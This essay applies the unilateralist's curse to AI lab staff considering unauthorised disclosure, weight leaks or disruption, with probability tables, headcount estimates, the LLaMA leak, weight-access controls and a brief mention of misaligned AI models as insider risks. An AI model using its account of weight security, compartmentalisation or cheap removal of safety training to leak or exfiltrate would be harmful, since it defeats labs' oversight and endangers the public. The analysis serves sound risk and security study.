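# Does the unilateralist's curse describe AI lab employees who consider drastic action?

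## The unilateralist's curse and why it is applied to AI lab staff

The unilateralist's curse is a statistical effect in decisions that any one member of a group can make alone. Someone in the group will act more often than is good, even when every member means well, because the decision falls to whoever rates the action most highly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the effect a simple mathematical form. Its examples come from vaccine research, geoengineering and journalism, but people who worry about AI have taken up the argument, which is relevant to staff at labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models.

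Suppose a lab employee finds internal test results that look alarming and believes the public would be better off seeing them, but has no permission to release them. The employee confides in a colleague, who doesn't dispute the results but says that several hundred other people can open the file and care about the public just as much. The colleague argues that if anyone releases it, it will be the person who most overestimates the good it would do, and that this is a reason for the employee not to release it.

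This reply does not depend on what is in the file, so it would work equally well against a disclosure about another model or danger, or against an employee with excellent judgement. An argument that general needs checking against the specific case, and the model behind it is simple enough to check.

Many lab employees share this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing an open statement is much less drastic than releasing a file, and it is unknown how many employees would consider doing the latter. Those who do consider it get little help. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about an organisation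 that supports insiders, describes worried staff who weigh an internal complaint, a regulator or the press almost entirely on their own. Most do not know whether their company has an internal whistleblowing policy.

There are good reasons to want lab employees to speak up. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it. The news outlet Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that a model can be dangerous while a lab uses it only internally, long before any release, when hardly anyone outside could notice. It also grants that executives have grounds to fear staff who give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The curse matters here because it would give employees a reason for restraint that has nothing to do with the company's interests, so even an employee who cares only about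 the public would have to take it seriously.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N people who can each take the same step. The step has a true value, V*, which is positive if the step would do good, negative if it would do harm, and the same whoever acts. Nobody knows V*, so each person relies on an estimate, equal to V* plus an error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are random and independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

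Now take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. A person refrains as long as the error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, that is, as long as d is no larger than −V*. The probability of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people refrain is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one person acts is whatever remains:

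P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, and V* is measured in standard deviations of one person's error. A step with V* = −1 is then harmful by about the size of a typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so one person acting alone takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is 29% with two people, 40% with three, 49.9% with four and 58% with five. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the figure passes 50% at four people, but it falls just short.) The risk keeps rising as the group grows, even though no member has become more reckless.

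The result depends heavily on how bad the step is, as the same formula shows for other values of V*:

| True value of the step | Chance that one person acts | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% |

The curse mostly affects steps that are mildly bad. Five people would almost never take a step worth −3, since at least one of them would have to be wildly wrong. But V* is a ratio of harm to error, so an equally harmful disclosure moves up or down the table depending on how good people's judgement is. Lab staff know a good deal that outsiders do not, but Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* observes that an employee sees private information from only one company, and that a competitor may hold the fact that matters. This gap is a large source of error for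 an employee judging whether a disclosure would slow a race between labs.

In the last row of the table, where a step is worth +1, a lone decision-maker wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while a group of five nearly always contains someone who goes ahead. Letting anyone act therefore helps when the step is good and does harm when it is bad, so the overall effect depends on how often each kind of step comes up. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, a single decision-maker gains 0.34 per step on average, and five people who can each act alone gain 0.21. The group of five does better once good steps outnumber bad ones by more than about 2.6 to 1. Someone who thinks that most of what labs keep secret ought to be public can accept the formula and still doubt that it supports staying silent.

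The curse can arise without selfishness or bias. An employee who sells documents, or leaks them out of spite, may do great harm, but that is not an instance of the curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the 2016 article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a general bias towards optimism would raise the risk of a harmful action even if only one person could act, for reasons unrelated to the curse. They also concede that the curse might usefully offset a bias towards pessimism, though they expect such cases to be rare.

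Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases suggest the curse but prove less than their algebra does. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, as many others could have done, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, but kept quiet because of the danger. When war came he changed his mind and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat chose badly. Even Austin's case could be explained more simply as one man's foolish idea. To show that the curse was at work, we would need to know how many others had considered the same step and declined, which is seldom recorded.

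### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this effect, the winner's curse, long before anyone applied it to the common good. When several bidders compete for something worth the same to all of them, such as the oil under a stretch of seabed, the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner probably overpays. The same effect appears when five people estimate the value of an action. If their errors are normally distributed, the highest of the five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero. An action whose true value is one standard deviation below zero will therefore look, on average, slightly worthwhile to the most optimistic person.

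A careful bidder allows for this by bidding less than the estimate. The employee with the file can make a similar adjustment by asking what a disclosure would be worth if everyone else who could make it had considered it and declined. The size of the discount requires a further calculation.

People do not seem to make such corrections unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a game theory paper, reports the mean bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers made offers to a seller. The seller accepts only if the item is worth little enough to part with at that price, so acceptance is a sign of low value. Buyers who ignored this would bid too much, and the average bid was 3.78, while fully rational players would bid about 3. In a version where acceptance gave no information about value, the average was 2.03 against a rational bid of about 2, which suggests that general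 eagerness did not cause the overbidding. In a third version, where ignoring the information should lead buyers to bid too little, they bid 0.74 on average against a rational bid of about 1. The buyers were seeking a profit and had no crowd of rivals, so the experiment is evidence about a habit of mind, but it does not measure how strongly the curse operates among lab staff.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one of them and becomes more reliable as the group grows. When any member can act alone, however, a larger group is more likely to take a harmful step. In the example of five people and a step worth −1, the group takes the step 58% of the time if any of them can act alone, but only 3% of the time if at least three must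 be in favour. The people and their errors are the same in both cases, but extreme opinions cancel in a vote, whereas the highest estimate decides under unilateral action.

Having clever and conscientious colleagues should therefore not reassure the employee, because their judgement would help only if some procedure combined it. Condorcet's result also holds under weaker assumptions than his own. Bostrom and colleagues cite work from 1983 showing that it is enough for members to be right more than half the time on average, and work from 1992 showing that the result can still hold when votes are somewhat correlated.

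### Spoiling

Everything so far concerns a step that one person can bring about. The same reasoning covers a project that one person can stop. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and one of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. In a body like that the most pessimistic member decides. If a project is in truth worth +1 and five people can each stop it, the chance that someone wrongly does so is 58%, the same figure as before, since stopping a project worth +1 is simply a step worth −1. (The Council is an imperfect example, as they concede, because some vetoes reflect national interests and not a different reading of the common good.)

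Disrupting a lab's work has this form. A lab does not ordinarily need each employee's consent, as a treaty needs each signatory's, and if one engineer resigns, it hires another. An employee who disrupts the work is exercising a veto that the job does not include. Of the people who could do this, the one who acts will be the one with the most pessimistic view of what the lab is building, and that view may be too pessimistic. The reply to this employee reverses the colleague's argument. The others who could have stopped the project think it is worth continuing, and the employee's estimate of its value may be the lowest of many.

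Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for both forms of the curse. When several people are acting for the common good and any one of them can take or spoil a step, each should be less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the excess action the curse would otherwise cause. The principle still leaves room for acting alone. They add that it seems to count against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which they treat as a difficulty for the principle.

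William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on teams that tried to make advanced AI safe and resigned after losing trust in its leadership, urges similar caution. His *Principles for the AGI Race* looks for rules that would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt and that limit the damage if the person following them is mistaken. One rule is to seek as broad and legitimate an authority for risky decisions as circumstances allow. Saunders rightly directs most of this advice at the labs. A lab that releases a dangerous model based on its own favourable estimate is also acting unilaterally, so anyone who applies the curse to employees should be willing to apply it to labs.

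### What counts as drastic action

Drastic action here means an employee's unauthorised disclosure of documents, leak of model weights, or disruption of the lab's work, meant to serve the public good. It does not include resigning and criticising the company in general terms, which is debated separately. The writer Scott Alexander opposes the idea that employees who think their lab is reckless should quit at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Vitalik Buterin (2026) disputes Alexander's position in *Contra Scott on SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", but the resignation, at least, is not unilateral in the model's sense. Only the employee can hand in their own notice, so N is one and the curse does not arise.

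The model applies differently to each kind of drastic action. When an employee discloses documents, much depends on who receives them. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes disclosures to the employer, to a government body and to the public. A regulator can check a file, ask for more, and decide to do nothing, so the employee's estimate alone does not decide the outcome, but publication allows no such review. In Bostrom and colleagues' example of a leak to the press, the material is published if just one outlet believes the public interest outweighs the risk, so publication becomes more likely as more journalists hold the material.

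Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once copies circulate, nobody can recall them, and the lab cannot apply later safety measures to them. Improper access to a model that still runs on a company's own systems is less serious. When an outside group got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, apparently through a contractor, it could use the model, but the reports did not describe a theft of weights. David Lindner, a security chief at another firm, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people had probably had access to the program and that a leak was close to inevitable. His remark reflects the intuition behind the formula, but it also covers careless and ill-meaning people. The curse would remain even if all of those thousands were careful and kind.

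Disruption is often the easiest of the three to reverse, since a lab can repair what someone has broken. Bostrom and colleagues hold that the curse persists in a milder form when others can undo a step, because undoing it takes effort and some of the harm may come before anyone notices. The two sides may also keep doing and undoing the step. Saunders mentions that a government might one day prefer sabotage to a dangerous race, but Saunders would not condone sabotage by anyone else.

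### Four assumptions

Whether the colleague's reply is good depends on how closely the employee's situation resembles the model, which rests mainly on four assumptions.

1. Several people can take the step. N is the number who could actually do so, which may be far smaller than the number on the payroll. The fit is good if many employees hold the same file and any of them could release it. It is bad if only one person has it, for then the formula gives the ordinary chance that one person is wrong.

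2. Their errors are independent. This is what permits multiplying F(−V*) by itself N times. The fit is good if people have formed their views separately and from different evidence, and bad if they have all read the same memo and talked it over at lunch. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that real agents are likely to share information, to start from different beliefs and to be unsure how many others there are, and that allowing for this would take a far more complex model.

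3. The step has a common value, meaning a value that is the same for everyone, so that people differ only in how they estimate it. The fit is good if all the staff want the same outcome and disagree about whether a disclosure would bring it nearer. If some put the company's success first and others the safety of strangers, the fit is bad. An employee who acts while the rest hold back may then have made no error at all.

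4. The act is decisive: it brings about the outcome by itself, whatever others do. Posting weights on the open internet comes close. A memo that changes nothing unless journalists, officials and other employees take it up does not.

An employee is not automatically justified in acting just because one of the curse's assumptions fails. If five people make the same error rather than independent ones, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 drops from 58% to 16%, which is still the chance that a single person gets it wrong. How well the curse applies also varies between employees, and between decisions by the same employee. It may fit a decision about model weights almost perfectly, but hardly fit a decision about writing to a regulator.

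## Counting the people who could act

The colleague in the example says that several hundred other people can open the file. That is a claim about N, the number of people able to act, and it is the easiest of the model's four assumptions to check. N depends on the act, even within one lab. Thousands of people may be able to tell a journalist about a policy that the whole company knows, while far fewer can pass on a restricted report and fewer still can leak a model's weights. An employee therefore has to specify the act before counting the people who could do it.

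### Headcounts

The count can start with the size of each lab's staff. On July 28, 2026, LinkedIn listed 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. Andrew Trask collected these headcounts to work out what share of each lab had signed that month's staff letter, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces them.

LinkedIn relies on what people write in their profiles, so its totals may include contractors, or former employees who never updated theirs. A better figure for Anthropic comes from its securities filing, which listed about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The filing's figure is close to the LinkedIn total but two months later, and the company was growing fast. If growth was steady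 between the filing's two dates, Anthropic had about 4,500 to 4,900 employees in late July, which makes the LinkedIn figure about 15% to 25% too high. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, which also implies about 5,300 employees. This is weak confirmation, since the average was probably calculated from the same headcount.

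The discrepancy at OpenAI is larger. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted to reach about 8,000. Even if OpenAI had reached 8,000 by July, LinkedIn's count would still be about 30% too high. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whom to count, because people elsewhere in Google may look after systems that DeepMind uses.

Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* describes a year in which Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Someone who joined Anthropic then could have known nearly everyone who shared a company secret. By September 2026, at least four in five of its employees had been there for less than two years, so a veteran's sense of how many people share such a secret may be too low by a factor of ten or more.

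When a fact is common knowledge across the industry, the number of people who could act on it is closer to the total for all three labs, about 26,000 on the LinkedIn figures. For example, employees at all three could tell the public that labs are cutting corners to keep up with each other, but they couldn't all disclose one lab's test results.

The exact number of employees isn't very important, because the most optimistic of 10,000 people is likely to be only slightly more optimistic than the most optimistic of 5,000. It matters far more whether 20 or 2,000 of them can take the step, which can't be determined from the total headcount.

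### From headcount to access

Access depends first on what an employee might disclose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. A lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers and control who reaches them, but it cannot gather insights into one place because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

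RAND is concerned with the theft of trade secrets, which a well-meaning employee would seldom have a reason to publish. But the contrast also applies to what such an employee might want to disclose. News that a model behaved alarmingly in a test spreads much as a clever training method does. Someone writes it up, others discuss it, and soon many people know the substance without having read the original report.

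Access to weights and access to insights can differ widely within one company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, to go with the five that an earlier RAND report defined for weights, and they note that an organisation might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. At such a lab, N could be small for a weight leak and large for a disclosure about how the lab trains its models, so the strength of the unilateralist's curse would have to be judged separately for each action.

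A second restriction is to require two people to authorise access. When Anthropic introduced its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the controls. This rule governs how people get access and doesn't specify how many employees can have it. It also departs from the model, in which each person can act alone. If two of five people had to agree before anyone could take a step worth −1, the chance of it happening would fall from 58% to 18%. The lower figure applies only if the second person knows what the first intends. Someone who approves a colleague's access for ordinary work has not agreed to a leak, so a two-party rule weakens the curse only to the extent that the approver can see and judge the purpose.

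Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights. It means dividing up information, staff and systems so that fewer people have complete knowledge. The division becomes stricter from the second security level to the fifth. The third level adds formal data classification and an insider-threat programme. At the top two levels, a lab might need isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require without recommending one, so an employee cannot learn from the levels how a particular lab is organised.

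Compartmentalisation lowers N, but it may also make each remaining person's judgement worse, because they have less information. Suppose that 100 people can take a harmful step with a value of −2 on the model's scale, which is relative to the size of people's errors. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them takes it. If the lab restricts access to 10 people but their errors are twice as large, the value of the same step becomes −1, and the chance is still 82%. A lab that wants to reduce the curse would therefore do better to give a small group full information than to give each member only part of it.

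The table sets out how N changes with the act. Its last column matters for anyone counting former colleagues.

| Step | Who counts towards N | What happens to N when someone leaves the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a practice the whole company knows | Nearly all staff, past and present | Stays the same |
| Releasing a restricted document | People who can open it and see what it means | Falls |
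| Describing what the document contains | Everyone who has read it or heard a reliable account | Stays the same |
| Leaking model weights | The few with access to them | Falls |
| Disrupting a project | People whose role gives them the means to stop it | Falls |

The people who could disrupt the company's work are the hardest to count, because N shrinks as the work they would stop is defined more narrowly. A single project may depend on a small team, whereas a larger and more varied group could interfere with the company's work in general.

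### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights happened in March 2023, and most of the people who could have caused it did not work for the company. Meta had let researchers request and download the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a couple of weeks, someone put them on a file-sharing network, where anyone could get them. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's information security team, discusses the leak with Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He considers it predictable that somebody will leak weights if thousands of researchers have access, and thinks Meta probably knew this when it gave them access.

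Meta could do little afterwards. It sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Better safeguards would not have solved the problem either. Meta worked hard on safety training for its next model, LLaMA 2, but Ladish's team found that anyone with the weights could remove that training for at most a couple of hundred dollars.

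The episode is persuasive evidence about N. Counting Meta's employees would have been the wrong way to estimate it, since the company had given thousands of outsiders the ability to act, and the weights spread almost at once.

The LLaMA leak is much weaker evidence for the curse itself, which assumes good intentions. The leaker may have believed that open access would benefit the world, wanted attention, or thought it was funny. If each of 2,000 people has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of leaking, a leak is as likely as not, and almost any motive could give someone a chance that small. The curse also requires the leak to have been harmful on balance, which is unclear. Meta made the weights of LLaMA 2 openly available a few months later, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the first leak was a disaster. The case supports Ladish's practical advice about access, but it would support it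 equally if every researcher had been selfish.

A lab's record of past leaks will also overstate how often the curse has operated there, unless someone separates the deliberate leaks from the accidental ones. An employee who lets something slip in casual conversation or at a conference has not weighed the public good at all. The report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues singles out such employees, and the experts they consulted rated human weaknesses among the most feasible ways for insights to leak.

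### Who belongs in the count

Return to the employee with the alarming test results, and suppose that the lab has 5,300 staff. Of these, 400 can open the folder that holds the file, 60 have read it, and six have told friends that the public ought to see it. (The numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible.)

The payroll figure is too high, because 4,900 of those people cannot open the file. The colleague's "several hundred" is better, but it is right only if everyone with access eventually reads the file. Someone who never reads it forms no estimate of what the step is worth, so they add nothing to the risk. The 340 who have not read the file should be counted only if they are likely to read it later, for instance because people are talking about it.

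It is tempting to go to the other extreme and count only the six who have thought of acting. This is the more serious mistake, because it leaves out exactly the people whose judgement should give the employee pause. The other 54 read the same results and moved on. Some may have decided within seconds that releasing them would do no good, and that too is an estimate, though a low one. An employee who counts only the six resembles a bidder at an oil auction who ignores every company that looked at the seabed and stayed away. (Some of the 54 may have kept quiet out of fear for their jobs, in which case their silence says less about what they thought the disclosure was worth.)

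So far the count covers only current staff. Contractors often have the same access as employees, as the Claude Mythos Preview incident suggests, and outside testers are a growing group. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that assess its models and safeguards from the inside, under protocols that cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and the timing of publication. These protocols give the assessors an authorised way to report what they find, so they may have less reason than employees to consider drastic action, but they can still form a view of the same evidence. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that government bodies should also treat AI models with authorised access to sensitive systems as insiders, which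 would add a lab's AI agents to the count.

Say that eight contractors and five outside testers have also read the file, which brings N for releasing it to 73. Another seven people read it before they left the company. They can no longer open it, but they can describe it, so N for describing the results is 80. If a manager then summarises the findings at a meeting of the whole company, thousands of people can pass on the gist, while the number who can release the file stays at 73. Releasing the file and describing the results may have very different values. A vague account of a frightening test could alarm people without giving a regulator anything to check, whereas the file might show how serious the problem is, or that it is less serious than it sounds.

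The employee will rarely have numbers this exact. A lab can look up who has opened a file, but an employee usually has to guess, and may not know about the testers or about colleagues who read the results and said nothing. It is more honest to use a range, here perhaps 60 to 400, than to pick the number that supports what one already wants to do, which would be six for an employee who wants to act and 5,300 for a colleague who wants to prevent it.

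## Calculating how the risk grows from five people to ten thousand

The employee's range of 60 to 400 people is wide, but it is precise enough for many actions. If the true value of releasing the file is −2, the chance that at least one person releases it is 75% with 60 people and over 99.9% with 400. If the true value is −4, the chance is 0.2% with 60 people and 1.3% with 400. The uncertainty about N matters mainly for values around −3, where the chance is 8% with 60 people and 42% with 400.

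These figures come from the same formula as the five-person example and again assume independent errors. The formula is easier to follow with p standing for the chance that one given person acts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Under the normal curve, p falls quickly as the step gets worse. It is about one in 6 for a step worth −1, one in 44 for −2, one in 740 for −3, one in 32,000 for −4 and one in 3.5 million for −5. The table shows the chance that at least one person acts, and its last column gives the group size at which that chance reaches 50%.

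| True value of the step | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | Group size for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 4 |
| −2 | 11% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 30 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 13% | 74% | nearly 100% | about 510 |
| −3.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| −4 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% | 27% | about 22,000 |
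| −5 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | about 2.4 million |

Since these values are relative to people's errors, a step worth −4 could be a moderate harm that everyone is good at judging.

### Two regimes

The product Np is the average number of people who would act if each decided without knowing about the others. When Np is well below one, two people rarely act on the same occasion, so everyone's individual chances add up and the risk is close to Np. Ten times as many people then means about ten times the risk. In the row for −4, the risk rises from 0.3% with 100 people to 3% with 1,000.

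Once Np is above one, each extra person adds less and less to the risk. Another person changes the outcome only if all N others have refrained, so that person adds p(1 − p)^N. For a step worth −3, the 101st person raises the risk by 0.12 percentage points, and the 5,001st raises it by less than 0.0002 points.

The effect of restricting access therefore depends on how harmful the act is. If a lab cuts the number of people who can take a step from 1,000 to 500, the risk of a step worth −4 halves, from 3.1% to 1.6%, and the risk of a step worth −3 falls from 74% to 49%. For a step worth −2, the risk stays at nearly 100%, and the lab would have to cut the group to about 30 people to bring it down to 50%. Likewise, if one careful employee among 1,000 holds back from a step worth −2, someone else will almost certainly take it, but a rule that all 1,000 followed could lower the risk.

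Bostrom and colleagues point out that the risk rises towards certainty as the group grows. This is true for any harmful step, but the rise can be too slow to matter. At −5 it would take 2.4 million people to reach even odds, about 90 times the combined LinkedIn headcount of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of cooling the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, which most cities could probably afford. With that many possible actors, Armstrong writes, it becomes almost certain that one of them will start. The formula supports this only if the project is mildly or moderately bad relative to the errors cities make in judging it. (Armstrong doubts that a city would really go ahead, because international agreements already restrain such projects.)

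The formula also holds each person's readiness to act constant, however many others could act. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) found that this readiness varied in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them AI researchers. Participants usually acted too readily, but they held back when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. If lab staff are similar, the figures for five people are too high, and the risk rises more steeply than the table suggests as a lab gives more people access.

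### The harm at which the risk reaches 50%

Solving F(−V*)^N = 0.5 gives the harm at which the risk is exactly 50% for a group of N people. This harm is 1.1 standard deviations for five people, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.8 for 10,000. In each case, the most optimistic person in the group has a 50% chance of overestimating the action's value by at least that much.

The largest error grows slowly with N because the normal curve thins out so fast. The chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the largest of N errors typically lies near the point where N times that chance equals one. Solving N × e^(−x²/2) = 1 gives x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. In *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) derive this as the leading term for normal errors, then subtract a correction that shrinks slowly as N grows.

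Without the correction, the rule gives values that are too high, 3.7 for 1,000 people and 4.3 for 10,000. A fuller version of the formula, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) takes from earlier work by Embrechts and others, lowers these to 3.1 and 3.7. These values are slightly below the exact 50% points because they mark the level of harm at which an average of one person would act, and the chance that at least one person acts is then about 63%. The simple rule is good enough to show how the risk grows, but the original formula is better for calculating a figure for a particular lab.

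In a larger group, the risk also falls more sharply as the harm grows. It drops from 90% to 10% between 0.3 and 2.0 standard deviations of harm with five people, and between 3.5 and 4.3 with 10,000. Spreading access over thousands of people therefore matters most for acts whose value is three to four standard deviations below zero. At least one of a hundred people would probably take a step worth −2, and even among 10,000, almost certainly no one would take a step worth −5. But widening access from 100 people to 10,000 raises the risk of a step worth −3.5 from 2.3% to 90%.

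Under the normal curve, the size of people's errors still matters more than the number of people, as in the example of compartmentalisation. If a step is worth −4, increasing the number of people from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the chance that someone takes it from 3% to 27%, but keeping 1,000 people and making their errors a quarter larger would raise it to 50%.

Armstrong gives a reason to expect large errors in the cases that worry people most. Extreme harms are rare, so people have little data on them and must rely on models, which lead them to very different conclusions. Armstrong gives future AI as an example. A lab employee judging whether a disclosure would prevent a disaster has no record of similar disclosures to learn from, so a harm that seems to be worth −4 may be worth only −2.

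### If extreme errors are more common

All of these results assume that errors in judgement follow a normal curve even at its far end. This assumption matters little for five people but a great deal for thousands. Checking it directly for lab staff would take tens of thousands of separate judgements about steps whose true value somebody already knew, and no lab could supply them.

Majumdar and colleagues describe how the largest of N independent errors grows under other assumptions. If the chance of a large error falls off exponentially, the largest error grows as ln N, which is faster than the square root of ln N. If the chance falls off as a power of the error's size, the largest error grows as a power of N. The Cauchy distribution, which falls off in this second way, looks like a bell curve, but extreme values are so common that it has no defined mean or standard deviation. The largest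 of N Cauchy errors grows in proportion to N.

The next table shows the harm at which the risk reaches 50%, measured in median errors so that the distributions can be compared. The median error is the size that half of all errors exceed. It equals the scale parameter for the Cauchy distribution and about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the normal distribution. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides, so its tails are heavier than the normal's and lighter than the Cauchy's.

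| People able to act | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 9.5 | about 460 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 12.8 | about 4,600 |

The assumed distribution of errors hardly matters with five people, but with 1,000 it determines whether the curse is limited to moderately bad steps or extends to disasters. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 1,000 people takes a step 100 times as harmful as the median error. If errors are normally distributed, the chance is practically zero. The number of people also matters much more with Cauchy errors, because doubling it raises the risk of a very harmful step as much as doubling the size of their errors does.

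Estimation experiments offer some evidence about how human errors are distributed. In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), people in France and Japan estimated quantities, and the researchers took the logarithm of the ratio of each estimate to the true answer. These values came close to a Cauchy distribution when people knew little about a quantity. The paper treats the Cauchy and normal distributions as two extremes of one family, and links a group's best-fitting distribution to how much its members already know. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) reports that estimates of a given quantity in earlier studies often came close to a Laplace distribution.

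These results don't carry over directly to a leak, because the participants were guessing numbers and the logarithm of a ratio makes no sense for a value that can be negative. Still, they suggest that the normal curve is optimistic wherever people know little. People know little about how a government or a rival lab would react to a disclosure, so the figures calculated from the normal curve for grave acts are probably too low.

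Errors may also have a ceiling, a case that Majumdar and colleagues treat separately. If nobody could overrate a step by more than three standard deviations, nobody would take a step worth −4, however many people considered it. Such a ceiling might exist for posting model weights on the open internet, if the harm were so plain that no well-meaning person could miss it.

### An observed rate of disclosure

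Another approach is to look at how often insiders have revealed secrets. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) does this to show that some popular conspiracy theories would require participants to be implausibly good at keeping secrets. It uses three secrets that came out. The first is PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed. The second is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third is unsound forensic testing at the FBI.

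| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and used this to calculate the yearly rate of disclosure per person. Repeating the calculation gives the same rates. At the lowest rate, a group of 10,000 insiders has a 3.9% chance of a disclosure in a year.

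The FBI rate is 60 times as high. If each of 10,000 people independently had that chance of disclosing, there would be a 91% chance that somebody would do so within a year. (Grimes's own formula gives 60%, because it caps the expected number of exposures at one a year.) In the reader comments on the paper, one critic objected that three values so far apart could not be used to derive a general rate. The paper's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest.

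A single case provides little information about the underlying rate. Even when the headcount is known exactly, one waiting time is compatible at the 95% confidence level with a rate from about 4% of Grimes's estimate to about five times it.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that some of its curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation that works only for a constant number. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation. The change does not affect the rates in the table or the 3.9% figure, which assume constant numbers, but calculations for a fast-growing lab should use the corrected version. If Anthropic grew steadily between the end of 2024 and September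 2026, its staff worked about 4,400 person-years, and at the lowest rate the chance of a disclosure during that period was 1.8%.

That is hard to believe, and critics have explained why the rate may be wrong. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, doubts that people are so discreet. He notes that the 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the agency's entire workforce, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens were involved. Grimes knew this and deliberately used the larger number to get a lower bound on the rate. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate per person who knew was about 100 times as high.

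Grimes averaged the rate over tens of thousands of mostly uninformed employees, so it only makes sense when applied to a whole payroll. The 73 people in the earlier example who had read the file are all full insiders. Multiplying 73 by Grimes's rate would give a chance of 0.03% a year, which is far too low.

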